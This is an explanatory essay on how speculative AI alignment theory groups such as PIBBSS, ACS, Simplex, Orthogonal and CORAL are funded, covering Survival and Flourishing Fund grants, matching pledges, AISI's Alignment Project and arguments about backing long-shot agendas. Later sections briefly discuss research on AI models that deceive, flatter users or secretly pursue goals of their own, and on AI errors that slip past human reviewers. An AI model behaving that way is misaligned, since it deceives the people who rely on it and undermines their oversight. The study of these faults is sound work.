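Kosoy expects her agenda to take many years, but CORAL has to apply for money in every funding round. So do the other groups that depend on Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped build Skype. Tallinn gives through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which asks a panel of evaluators where his money would do the most good. From 2022 to 2025, the fund listed about $4 million for the five groups, most of it from Tallinn. They could claim about $1.3 million of this only if they raised money from other donors.

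### Grants to the five groups

ACS has had the most uneven income. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2022) recommended $425,000 for it in the first half of that year. The next round, *SFF-2022-H2 S-Process Recommendations* (2022), included nothing for any of the five groups. In late 2023 the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) listed $243,500 for ACS, including money from Lightspeed Grants, a parallel programme with different evaluators but the same main funder. The *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) lists $64,000 for ACS, and the *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists $706,000. Swings this large make it very hard for a group with six contributors to plan.

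PIBBSS first appears in the fund's *SFF-2023-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2023), with $460,000. Its other large backer is Open Philanthropy, which advises the foundation Good Ventures on grants. According to Good Ventures' *PIBBSS — AI Safety Summer Fellowship (2025)* (2025), Open Philanthropy recommended three grants to PIBBSS in April 2025, totaling $1,686,290. It recommended them under "capacity building" to support the summer fellowship. The largest sum that any of the five groups is known to have received was therefore for training researchers, and the funder didn't have to believe in a particular theory to provide it.

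Simplex started with much less. In 2024 its two founders appealed for donations on Manifund, a public fundraising website, to hire two scientists and two engineers for a year. Their first donation came from the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund. Tallinn's fund eventually recommended $74,000, enough to pay one person for about 15 months at the rate PIBBSS gave its affiliates. Simplex isn't on the fund's 2025 list, but it had a grant from Astera by August of that year, according to *Understanding intelligence* (Mahalingam, 2025).

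| Group | Date | Source | Amount | Details |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIBBSS | March 2023 | Good Ventures | – | Earlier support |
| | First half of 2023 | Survival and Flourishing Fund | $460,000 | $200,000 paid in advance |
| | Second half of 2023 | Survival and Flourishing Fund | $186,000 | |
| | April 2025 | Good Ventures | $1,686,290 | Summer fellowship |
| | 2025 | Survival and Flourishing Fund | $1,014,000 | $994,000 only if matched |
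| ACS | First half of 2022 | Survival and Flourishing Fund | $425,000 | |
| | Second half of 2023 | Survival and Flourishing Fund | $243,500 | $231,500 of it from Lightspeed |
| | 2024 | Survival and Flourishing Fund | $64,000 | |
| | 2025 | Survival and Flourishing Fund | $706,000 | $306,000 only if matched |
| Simplex | 2024 | AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | – | First donation |
| | 2024 | Survival and Flourishing Fund | $74,000 | $45,000 paid in advance |
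| | By August 2025 | Astera Institute | – | |
| Orthogonal | By spring 2023 | Long-Term Future Fund | – | |
| | Second half of 2023 | Survival and Flourishing Fund | $713,000 | Lightspeed and an advance |
| CORAL | 2025 | Survival and Flourishing Fund | $140,000 | $50,000 paid in advance |

The fund's figures are recommendations, and a few may never have become grants. The table also leaves out awards that are hard to assign to a group. Lightspeed recommended $75,500 for "Shai Interpretability Research" in 2023, probably for Adam Shai's work before he co-founded Simplex. ALTER, which then housed Kosoy's team, received $400,000 in 2022 and $339,900 in 2023, but it also had other projects to fund.

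Lightspeed recommended $493,000 for Orthogonal, in instalments of $438,000 and $55,000. Orthogonal had also received a $275,000 Speculation Grant, an advance that the fund pays before its evaluators finish. This advance replaced the second instalment, so Orthogonal was due $438,000 + $275,000 = $713,000. Longterm Wiki's *General support of Alignment in Complex Systems Research Group*, a page in a database of grants, lists only $55,000 for Orthogonal in 2023, which is the instalment that the advance replaced.

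Orthogonal's award was the largest the fund made to any of the five without a matching condition. At $100,000 per person per year, $713,000 would pay the group's two named researchers for three and a half years. A shortage of funds therefore doesn't obviously explain why the group published so little after 2023, unless it hired more people or never received all the money.

### How the S-Process divides the money

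The fund calls its method the S-Process, short for "Simulation Process". Each evaluator estimates, for every applicant, how much good the next dollar would do at each level of funding. For example, a group's first $100,000 might keep its only researcher employed, while its tenth $100,000 might pay for a conference. Tallinn makes similar estimates for the evaluators, and these determine how much of his money each one directs. As the fund described it in 2023, a program then goes through the evaluators in turn, each time giving some money to the applicant that evaluator values most at that point. The evaluators discuss the results, revise their estimates and run the program again. Tallinn can adjust the final amounts.

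Suppose three evaluators have $100,000 each to divide between a theory group and a group that tests language models. One evaluator values funding the theory group at 9 and the testers at 5. The other two value funding the theory group at 1 and the testers at 5. If these values stay the same however much each group receives, a committee that used the average would give the testers all $300,000, because their average is 5 and the theory group's is about 3.7. When the evaluators take turns, the theory group gets $100,000 from its one supporter. The fund intends this result, because it prefers applicants that excite at least one evaluator to those that everyone finds acceptable.

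Since 2024 the fund has also used a simulated evaluator, the Synthetic Mean Recommender, which averages everyone's estimates. In the example, it would give all its money to the testers. But in the 2024 round it supplied $52,000 of ACS's $64,000 and $69,000 of Simplex's $74,000. Apparently, several evaluators thought fairly well of the two groups that year, but hardly anyone made them a priority. ACS received a much larger award in 2025 because a few people valued it highly.

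### Who supported theory in 2025

Twelve evaluators took part in the 2025 round. Six were on the Main Track, three on the Fairness Track and three on the Freedom Track, whose theme is preventing AI from concentrating authority. Besides PIBBSS, ACS and CORAL, at least eight other recipients did theoretical or otherwise speculative work. They included the Agent Foundations Field Network (AFFINE), the Topos Institute, which does mathematical research, and Wentworth and Lorell, who had written about Simplex's fractal. The table gives their awards in thousands of dollars:

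| Recipient | Main Track | Freedom Track | Simulated average | Total | Only if matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIBBSS | 12 | 1,002 | 0 | 1,014 | 994 |
| ACS | 17 | 689 | 0 | 706 | 306 |
| Eisenstat Research Program | 251 | 195 | 147 | 593 | 0 |
| John Wentworth | 108 | 120 | 30 | 258 | 0 |
| AFFINE (two awards) | 43 | 161 | 40 | 244 | 0 |
| David Lorell | 80 | 110 | 40 | 230 | 0 |
| Topos Institute | 7 | 211 | 2 | 220 | 20 |
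| James Payor | 105 | 34 | 63 | 202 | 0 |
| CORAL | 47 | 71 | 22 | 140 | 0 |
| Live Theory | 69 | 59 | 0 | 128 | 70 |
| Mathematical Metaphysics Institute | 85 | 0 | 0 | 85 | 0 |
| **Together** | **824** | **2,652** | **344** | **3,820** | **1,390** |

None of the eleven groups received money from the Fairness Track. Together they received $3.82 million of the round's $34.33 million, or 11 per cent. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) puts the round's spending on AI at about $29 million, so these groups received at most 13 per cent of that. The AI Futures Project alone was recommended for more than half as much as all eleven combined.

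Freedom Track evaluators supplied 98 per cent of the money for PIBBSS and ACS and 46 per cent for the other nine, close to their 41 per cent share of the whole round. Evaluators on different tracks therefore agreed that some theoretical work deserved money, and only PIBBSS and ACS depended almost entirely on the Freedom Track.

The method may explain part of this pattern. If the Freedom Track had already given PIBBSS a million dollars, a Main Track evaluator who liked the fellowship might still think the next dollar would do more good elsewhere, so the small sums from the Main Track do not prove a low opinion. In 2024, however, a different set of Main Track evaluators still gave ACS nothing, even though there was no such large award.

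The track's theme doesn't explain much either. ACS's work on gradual disempowerment fits it well, and PIBBSS's fellowship less obviously, but the fund reported that evaluators had crossed track boundaries so often that the distinctions meant less than usual. PIBBSS and ACS depended more on the judgment of three people than on the theme. Nell Watson and Zvi Mowshowitz agreed to publish their names, and the third stayed anonymous. The list doesn't show how much each contributed.

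Watson and Mowshowitz were also on the Freedom Track in 2024, when it gave ACS $12,000. In 2025 it gave ACS 57 times as much, though the track's total had grown only about fourfold, to $14 million. So keeping some of the same evaluators from one year to the next doesn't make a group's income predictable.

*Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) lists the increases the fund's evaluators would have recommended with more money. An extra $15 million would have brought METR, which evaluates AI models, another $1.21 million. PIBBSS's charity isn't on the list, which includes only increases of at least $100,000 or at least a tenth of the applicant's request. A larger budget would therefore probably not have made PIBBSS's income much larger or less dependent on the Freedom Track.

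### Promises that other donors have to complete

The 2025 round also introduced matching pledges, which Tallinn pays only if the recipient raises money from others. PIBBSS's $1,014,000 award, nominally its second-largest, consisted of a $994,000 matching pledge and a $20,000 advance it had already received.

An applicant that asks for a matching pledge chooses its own deadline and rate, from 25 cents to $4 for each dollar it raises. PIBBSS chose a one-to-one match, so it needed $994,000 from other donors by 30 June 2026 to claim the full amount. ACS chose $1.50 for each dollar, so it needed only $204,000 to claim its full $306,000, but its deadline was the end of 2025. Either group would still receive matching funds for whatever it raised if it fell short, so PIBBSS would receive $400,000 if it raised $400,000.

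The fund wants the pledges to give its recipients more sources of income and to let other donors help decide how much each group should get. In *Matching grants for fundraising outside of the S-Process*, it says it also wants a predictable relationship with those donors. The pledge makes fundraising easier for a recipient, since anyone who gives PIBBSS a dollar can bring in two. But a single large foundation could meet the whole condition, leaving PIBBSS dependent on two funders instead of one.

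The pledges probably also enlarged some awards. An applicant that chose a pledge got a boost in the S-Process calculation, which counted the benefit of the outside money the applicant would have to raise. PIBBSS might have received less if it had asked for cash. More than a third of the money for the eleven theoretical recipients was conditional, compared with a little over a quarter for the whole round, but this is almost entirely due to PIBBSS.

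All this makes a fellowship hard to plan. The 2026 cohort in London started in June, the same month as the deadline. Unless donors had given enough by then, PIBBSS had to choose its fellows and promise them stipends before it knew how much of the pledge it would receive. A research group has a similar problem when it wants to offer a two-year contract.

The fund's next round doesn't offer much more certainty. It takes six to eight months, uses new evaluators and requires a new application from everyone, including past grantees, who aren't guaranteed further support. The fund expected to announce the main results in September 2026. It estimated that it would give away $20 million to $40 million, including $6 million to $12 million set aside for climate change, animal welfare and human enhancement. That would leave $14 million to $28 million for all other causes, less than the fund recommended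 in 2025.

The Freedom Track has a budget of $2 million to $4 million for 2026. Repeating its 2025 awards to PIBBSS and ACS, which totalled $1.69 million, would use 42 to 85 per cent of that. The track had the same budget in 2025 but recommended $14 million, so it may exceed its budget again. Still, it would be risky for either group to count on similar awards in 2026.

### Sponsors, hosts and stipends

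Most of these groups are too small to run their own charity. The fund can pay a non-profit project only if the project is a charity or has a fiscal sponsor, an existing charity that receives the grant on the project's behalf and takes legal responsibility for it. The sponsor typically keeps the accounts and pays the researchers, often for a percentage of the grant. This lets someone with a theory but no organisation apply without first spending months on paperwork, though they need an agreement with a sponsor beforehand.

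A few sponsors handle grants for a large share of these groups. Epistea, a Czech non-profit, has received money for ACS, PIBBSS, Simplex and Live Theory. Ashgro has done the same for Orthogonal, CORAL and AFFINE, and shares the Eisenstat programme with MIRI. Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong, sponsors Wentworth and Lorell. Sharing sponsors keeps administrative costs low, but a legal or financial problem at one sponsor could delay salaries at several groups at once. PIBBSS no longer faces this risk, because by 2025 its grants went to its own charity, Principles of Intelligence.

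ACS also has a university host, but all its awards from the fund went to Epistea and none to Charles University.

Individuals and new groups often begin with a regrant, money that one funder gives to another to hand out in smaller amounts. The Long-Term Future Fund, an early supporter of Orthogonal, works this way. Zhang, Parikh and colleagues report in *May 2023 to March 2024* (2024) that the fund paid out $5.36 million in 141 grants over eleven months, an average of about $38,000. It approved 19 per cent of applications. An average grant would pay someone at PIBBSS's affiliate rate for seven to eight months, which is enough to try out an idea but not to build a group.

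Regrants also make funding look more diverse than it is. Tallinn's two programmes recommended about $762,000 for the Long-Term Future Fund in late 2023. A researcher with grants from that fund and the Survival and Flourishing Fund could therefore be receiving Tallinn's money through both.

PIBBSS copes with uncertain income partly by paying fellows stipends instead of salaries, so it can accept fewer of them in a bad year without dismissing anyone. The fellows carry the risk, since they have to find other work after three months. Stipends are a fairly small part of the cost. Twenty fellows at $4,000 a month for three months would cost $240,000, about a seventh of what Open Philanthropy recommended in April 2025. The rest has to cover expenses such as housing, offices, mentors and staff, and perhaps later cohorts.

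CORAL has no such flexibility, because its work depends on two people who have spent years learning the theory. At PIBBSS's affiliate rate, paying both would cost $120,000 a year. CORAL's 2025 award of $140,000 would cover both for 14 months and leave nothing for a third researcher.

### Government and laboratory money

Until recently, researchers with a conceptual agenda had few places to apply besides funds like these. In July 2025 the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) launched the Alignment Project, an international programme with more than £15 million. According to AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, new partners later brought the total to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services also support the programme. So some of the money for alignment theory now comes from companies that build or sell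 advanced AI.

The first round attracted more than 800 applications from 466 institutions. AISI shortlisted 101 and funded 60, so fewer than one application in thirteen succeeded. The average award is at most £450,000, and probably less because AISI planned to open a second round in summer 2026. Even £450,000 would be several times what CORAL received from Tallinn's fund.

The programme supports conceptual work, with projects in mathematics, learning theory, economics, cognitive science and other fields. In one, the economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris are using the theory of incentives and information to study how to control AI systems, including what an AI should remember and forget. In another, the physicists Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are testing a training method whose results should follow a known probability distribution, which would make it easier to predict what kind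 of model it produces. A third, from Yoshua Bengio's non-profit LawZero, pairs a component that proposes hypotheses with one that checks them. None of these three comes from the five groups, though the other 57 awards include many more theorists.

Bergemann, Morris, Silverstein and Ganguli are the kind of people PIBBSS was set up to recruit, and they can now use their methods on alignment without leaving Yale, MIT or Stanford. Sequent, the large non-profit that started in June 2026, may compete for some of the same researchers and could offer them longer jobs than a fellowship does. More money for theory may therefore bring the five groups more competition for staff as well as more places to apply for funding.

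The Alignment Project also chooses grantees differently from Tallinn's fund. It judges applications on feasibility, actionability and innovation, then sends shortlisted applications to expert reviewers and a moderation board. Applicants with laboratories, students and a two-year plan should do well under those criteria. A proposal like QACI, which needs an AI that nobody knows how to build, would probably do better with a single enthusiastic evaluator.

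## Whether funders should back speculative agendas

A proposal that excites only one evaluator may be a good investment or a mistake, and few funders know enough to tell which. Ryan Kidd helps run MATS, a training programme that pairs newcomers with established alignment researchers. He gave PIBBSS $25,000 through Manifund. In *Why I funded PIBBSS* (2024), he wrote, "I don't really know how to evaluate such research myself," and said he preferred to defer to people who did.

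Kidd thought much of the research PIBBSS supported might have a low chance of succeeding, but could become critical if his expectations were wrong. Many alignment plans depend on AI systems that are good enough to help with alignment research but not yet dangerous. Basic research would matter more if those systems didn't help, if AI abilities jumped suddenly, or if artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most human mental work, took longer than he expected. He considered MATS's mix of half basic and half applied research the better strategy overall. But AI companies and MATS already covered that kind of research, so he saw a place for PIBBSS's more speculative portfolio.

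He also wanted more of the people MATS calls "connectors", who link theory to experiment and sometimes start a new line of research. He thought they ideally needed 12 to 24 months of support, whereas MATS runs for ten weeks with an optional four-month extension and picks people who suit its existing mentors. He also thought PIBBSS had a decent record of bringing in experienced academics from outside computer science, such as Shai.

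Kidd had reservations too. He hadn't examined how PIBBSS chose its fellows, and he doubted his money would change much given the size of its budget. So he gave the minimum the application would accept, which left other donors time to look at it. That policy is sensible for a donor who can't judge the work, as long as another donor can judge it.

### Looking under the streetlight

John Wentworth made a much harsher case for unusual research in December 2024. *The Field of AI Alignment* opens with the joke about a drunk who loses his keys in the park but searches under a streetlight because he can see there. Wentworth thinks most alignment researchers similarly work on the problems that are easiest to make progress on, rather than the ones that matter most.

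Wentworth uses two invented newcomers to explain how this could happen. Alice spends a few months on how to find out what an AI knows when its reports may be false. She realises she has made no progress and moves to another subject. Bob works on debate, in which AIs argue and a person judges, and produces some small results. Funders can see Bob's results but can't easily see whether they make anyone safer, so they renew his grant. After enough rounds of funding, most of the field works on problems like Bob's, although nobody decided that those problems mattered more. Companies choose in a similar way. In another of Wentworth's stories, a chief executive consults two safety thinkers and adopts the theory that lets him keep racing.

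Wentworth also describes researchers who glimpse the hard part of a problem, see no way to start, and go back to something easier. He proposes recruiting people with about as much technical knowledge as a physics postdoc, who can borrow tools from other problems, and letting them form a mostly separate community.

The story of Alice and Bob explains how a field could go wrong but doesn't show that it has. Wentworth says the easy problems might be the right ones, and he assumes the field has failed. A critical reviewer replied that much of what Wentworth calls streetlighting is a correct preference for solvable problems. Gietelink Oldenziel, who had helped organise a conference Wentworth praised, answered with a parody about a physicist who finds it easier to dismiss other people's research than to understand it.

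Separation can protect good ideas from fashion, but it can also keep a community from hearing criticism of its bad ones. In the comments on *The Field of AI Alignment*, a researcher whom MIRI had once supported blamed some of its failures on an echo chamber and too little interest in earlier research.

The more specific worry is that the mainstream approaches could fail together if an assumption they share is wrong. James, a sceptic who commented on Kidd's essay, thought all the prominent ones relied heavily on AI improving gradually. But he doubted that theory would help, because companies would keep using the easier methods until it was too late. He thought two things could change this, both unlikely: evidence of a sudden jump that was strong enough to stop the companies, or a theoretical method that worked better even if progress was gradual.

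Leo Gao drew a different lesson from the history of AI. For years, experts in language and vision dismissed neural networks as shallow pattern matching. Many academics disliked GPT-2, and hardly anyone noticed the first major paper on how performance improves with scale. The experts' mistake supports backing unpopular ideas, but the idea that won was crude and empirical, and its critics were looking for the true essence of language. Gao thought interpretability might now be in a similar position. Wentworth partly agreed, saying interpretability could plausibly handle the core problems with about ten times as much time.

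### Ten long shots

A funder who can't tell which unusual idea is right can still fund several. AE Studio, a company that came to alignment from work on brain–computer interfaces, argues for "many shots on goal" in *The Neglected Approaches Approach*. It reasons that researchers have explored only a small part of the possible directions, and that the popular ones may be the best only among similar approaches.

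Suppose, purely for illustration, that a funder backs ten agendas with a 3 per cent chance of success each. If they succeed or fail independently, the chance that all ten fail is 0.97¹⁰, or 74 per cent, which leaves a 26 per cent chance of at least one success. Other invented assumptions give much lower figures:

| Assumption about the ten agendas | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| Independent, 3% each | 26% |
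| All need an assumption that is 30% likely to be true; if it is, each has a 10% chance | 20% |
| All need an assumption that is 6% likely to be true; if it is, each has a 50% chance | 6% |
| All succeed or fail together, 3% | 3% |
| Independent, 0.3% each | 3% |

In the first four rows, each agenda has the same 3 per cent chance. In the third row, adding a hundred more agendas of the same kind would not raise the funder's overall chance above 6 per cent. Splitting the ten into two groups of five that rest on separate assumptions would raise it to 11 per cent. So a funder should care more about whether the agendas rest on separate assumptions than about how many there are.

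Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), of the AI Security Institute, describe the same mistake in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*. They imagine ten papers that each give evidence that a new AI isn't secretly pursuing a goal of its own. The evidence looks overwhelming until someone notices that all ten papers rely on the same theory of how such systems behave.

Of the five groups, Orthogonal and CORAL both want to give an AI a precisely defined goal, so they could fail for the same reason. ACS doubts that people have such goals, and Simplex's theory doesn't need them. CORAL and Simplex are therefore less likely to fail together than CORAL and Orthogonal, which matters to a funder choosing two groups to back. But all five groups need enough time, and developers willing to use what they find.

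The last row is the most troubling, because nobody can tell an agenda with a 3 per cent chance of success from one with a 0.3 per cent chance. Experience helps very little. A funder who starts out thinking the two figures equally likely, and then watches ten such agendas fail, should still give the higher figure a probability of 43 per cent.

A successful theory also has to be needed and used. If current methods have a 30 per cent chance of failing, and developers would then have a 30 per cent chance of adopting the new theory in time, the 26 per cent falls to about 2 per cent. A few million dollars would still be very well spent on a 2 per cent chance of averting a catastrophe. But if each agenda has only a 0.3 per cent chance of success, the overall figure is less than 0.3 per cent, and ordinary safety research might easily do more with the money.

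### What the same money could do elsewhere

Leopold Aschenbrenner argued for ordinary methods in *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* (2023). He respected Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI, but was sceptical of Christiano's attempt to solve alignment with elaborate mathematics. Almost all progress in deep learning had come from experiments, often through crude tricks, and Aschenbrenner expected the same of progress in alignment.

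This is a reasonable starting point, but alignment is harder to test than capability. Someone who wants a more capable model can train it, test it and try again. Alignment researchers have to rely on indirect measurements, because nobody can safely release a superhuman AI to see whether it betrays people.

Theorists usually get even less feedback. Ammann, who had by then stepped down from running PIBBSS, wrote in reply to Kidd that she hadn't been entirely happy with its research results in the first two years. She had seen many theoretical ideas that seemed compelling but never led to anything people could use, because no experiment forced the theorists to be specific. She still strongly favoured theory, but wanted it to make testable predictions about real systems. Connor Leahy of Conjecture had similarly said of philosophy that people are very bad at long chains of abstract reasoning unless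 they regularly check their reasoning against reality.

Adam Scholl, another commenter, asked whether PIBBSS would have admitted Darwin, Carnot or Shannon, since he doubted they had relied on quick tests of existing systems. Teixeira, PIBBSS's research director, thought it would have, and suspected that Carnot and Shannon had learned a good deal from the industry of their day. Others pointed to Einstein, who took about ten years to get from his first inkling to a theory. Such examples are of limited use to a funder. We remember Einstein because he was right, and in year five a funder would have had trouble distinguishing him from people who never succeeded.

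Speculative research also takes people away from methods that already help. A good programmer who spends two years on formal goals can't spend them testing models. This matters more for groups that hire people already in the field than for PIBBSS, because many of its fellows were in philosophy or neuroscience and might never have worked on AI safety otherwise.

The possibility that this research will help AI companies is harder to weigh. One comment on Wentworth's essay satirizes the problem with a story about a minivan heading for a cliff. A passenger accepts money from "Acceleration Capital" to build safe rocket boosters, and another wonders whether the first has just built a faster engine. The criticism applies at least as well to mainstream safety research, which often makes products more useful. Theory is a particular concern only when a result could improve training itself, as Simplex's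 and CORAL's might. A funder can ask such groups what they would withhold, but Orthogonal's caution about publishing shows that withholding work makes it hard for outsiders to assess.

### How long there is

CORAL's research may take many years, so its value depends heavily on when AI becomes dangerous. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland forecast when an AI company would rather dismiss all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software, a milestone called "automated coder". In April 2026, Kokotajlo's median was mid-2028 and Lifland's was mid-2030. Their timelines had become slightly shorter by August, according to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

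Experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) think AGI is 80 per cent likely to arrive before 2100. If it does, their median forecast is 2050. Superforecasters, people with a strong record of predictions, say 2047. The experts put a quarter of the probability before 2039 and another quarter after 2065.

The two forecasts are closer than their dates suggest because they concern different milestones. The institute defines AGI as AI that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of a person. AI could replace programmers long before it meets that definition, but AI that writes all of a company's software might also shorten the remaining time to AGI.

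The experts may be underestimating the pace of AI progress. In the same survey, they expected that by the end of 2026 the best AI would complete tasks that take a person 3.4 hours, with 80 per cent reliability. Before the survey closed in May, METR had already measured a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes.

The experts' figures put the chance of AGI before 2039 at about 20 per cent (80 per cent of 25 per cent), so an agenda that takes ten years would probably be ready in time. On Kokotajlo's view, it would probably be too late unless AI did much of the work or governments enforced a pause. A funder who finds both views equally plausible would give it at least a 40 per cent chance of arriving in time. Uncertainty about timing therefore cuts the agenda's value by a little more than half, while the uncertainty between 3 and 0.3 per cent changes it tenfold. Short timelines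 are a good reason to prefer results that are useful before the theory is complete, but they aren't enough to decide whether to fund an agenda.

### If AI does the research

Automated research could make up for lost time, or make human theorists unnecessary. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, an Anthropic study, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested automated research on part of mainstream alignment. They chose ten faults, such as deception and telling users what they want to hear, and assigned five Claude Opus 4.8 agents to each. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained a small language model for about half an hour and received a score. It could repeat this for up to two days.

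The score measured how much of the gap between the original model and a perfect one the method had closed. Chen and colleagues combined several tests with a geometric mean, so that closing 80 per cent of the gap on one test and 20 per cent on another scored 40 per cent instead of 50. An agent that made no progress on one of the tests scored zero overall.

Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that, for all ten faults, the agents' top method also improved the model on a test the agents had never seen. On seven of the faults, 28 experienced researchers also spent up to eight hours per idea. The agents overtook the best human idea for each of these faults, after 6.4 hours on average. For deception, the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap and people closed 20 per cent. The comparison favours the agents, since the researchers couldn't revise their ideas and the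 agents' figure is the best of about 150 attempts. But an agent costs about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a researcher.

Chen and colleagues also started 30 runs with a human idea and let another 30 choose their own. The human ideas made no difference. This seems to weaken the case for funding human guidance, though all 60 runs could draw on decades of human research. When the team removed the literature review in a single run on flattery, the share of the gap closed fell from 29.4 to 20.7 per cent.

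The agents also stayed close to the methods that literature already favoured. On flattery, 98 per cent of their methods used the same basic approach. When Chen and colleagues accepted only methods that another model classified as novel, the winning method did much better than the usual one in an independent audit of power-seeking, but worse in an audit of flattery. Cheap automated research could therefore worsen the streetlight effect Wentworth describes, unless someone asks the agents for unusual ideas.

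All of these tasks came with a score. Chen and colleagues earlier presented the study as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, but the paper's title omits "reliably" and adds "well-characterized". They warn that the results may not carry over to research that is hard to check. CORAL's and ACS's search for the right definitions is hard to check.

Bowkis and colleagues expect AI's mistakes on such problems to be especially hard for people to catch. Training on human approval removes the errors reviewers notice and leaves the rest. As AI takes over more of the work, they write, people will end up judging that work much as a funding body judges the results of a grant. Kidd was already in that position with PIBBSS and couldn't evaluate the research.

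The best argument for paying human theorists now comes from a scenario Kidd imagined, in which governments halt work on superintelligence while AI systems try to solve alignment. In that scenario, existing agent foundations research would help people check the results. James found this the most persuasive case for such research, but he was unsure how quickly human oversight would weaken once AI went beyond familiar concepts. He also suggested waiting for the pause before starting projects that take many years. Waiting would be risky for something like infra-Bayesianism, because so few people understand it and training reviewers would take time.

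In *Can we safely automate alignment research*, Joe Carlsmith suggests that automated researchers could instead start with extensive experimental work on how to evaluate alignment research, including the kind that people find hard to check. If that succeeded, fewer human theorists would be needed. A funder who takes both possibilities seriously has good reason to support a few experts in each theoretical tradition, but much less reason to pay large teams to finish the theories without automation.

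### What a funder can check early

A prediction made in advance is the most useful evidence, because even a funder who can't follow the mathematics can check whether it came true. The fractal that Simplex predicted is a good example. Chen and colleagues had their agents write up each method before seeing any results, then froze the text so that nobody could change the explanation afterwards. A funder could ask researchers to do the same at almost no cost. The prediction also has to be about something important, since a theory can be right about three-letter toy data and useless for real models.

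Checking a theorem is easier than judging how useful it is. Expert reviewers can confirm that CORAL's regret bound follows from its assumptions, but not that those assumptions describe an AI anyone will build. A funder could ask the theorist which assumption a real system is most likely to break, then have someone who builds such systems review the answer.

If other people use a result, at least one outsider has found it worth the effort. Researchers outside Simplex, for instance, reproduced its belief geometry. But Wentworth complains that popularity goes to easy work, and Gao's example of the neglected scaling paper shows that important work can go unused for some time. Funders should therefore count outside use in a young agenda's favour and hold its absence only slightly against it. One commenter on Wentworth's essay noted that funders can hardly choose between people whose work will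 stay hard to judge for years, and offered no solution.

Ammann's "Idea Readiness Level", adapted from a scale that engineers use for new technology, helps a little. She wanted PIBBSS to take ideas at levels 1 to 3, where hardly anyone supports them, and raise them to levels 5 to 7, where they have some evidence that outsiders can understand. A funder using such a scale might expect only a clear prediction from a one-year-old agenda, but a result from a five-year-old one.

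### Paying in stages

Funders can build these checks into their grants by paying in stages. For example, a funder could give ten agendas $100,000 each, then give the three most promising another $400,000 each. This costs $2.2 million, less than half the $5 million needed to fund all ten fully. If each agenda has the illustrative 3 per cent chance of success used earlier, and one that would have succeeded has an 80 per cent chance of passing the check, staging lowers the chance of at least one success from 26 to 22 per cent.

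If the check rewards easy results, as Wentworth fears, such an agenda might have only a 20 per cent chance of passing, and the chance of a success would fall to about 6 per cent. Choosing three of the ten by lottery would give 9 per cent, so a check this bad would be worse than choosing at random. Funders who can't find a good check should make the first grant longer, or give smaller grants to more agendas.

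Prizes avoid this problem by paying only for finished work. They suit questions with a recognisable answer, such as a proof that some prior resists planted data, but they don't support anyone during the years before the proof. Funders could also offer prizes for convincing demonstrations that an approach can't work. In Wentworth's story, Alice learned something valuable about a hard problem but had nothing to show for it. If a prize had led her to explain why she was stuck, the next person might have saved several months.

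Outside review would help donors who, like Kidd, defer to experts they haven't vetted. He urged PIBBSS to publish how it selects people and research directions and to ask for criticism. Clem, who led the fellowship that year, agreed this was important and said PIBBSS didn't do it very well. For a theory that only a handful of people understand, a funder may have to pay a mathematician for a few months just to learn it. The reviewer should have no stake in the outcome of the review, and should publish an explanation the next reviewer can build on.

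A stopping rule is most useful when the researchers help write it before the grant begins. For Simplex, the rule might be to reconsider funding if, within two years, nobody can match a model's supposed beliefs with known answers in ordinary text. For ACS, it might be to stop funding the mathematics of hierarchical agency, while still funding the experiments, if the theory has produced no testable prediction by then. The rule should allow for exceptions, because researchers sometimes discover that they set the wrong target. But they should have to justify continuing to someone who is free to refuse, and a funder who expects automated coders in 2028 should ask for that justification sooner than one who expects AGI in 2050.
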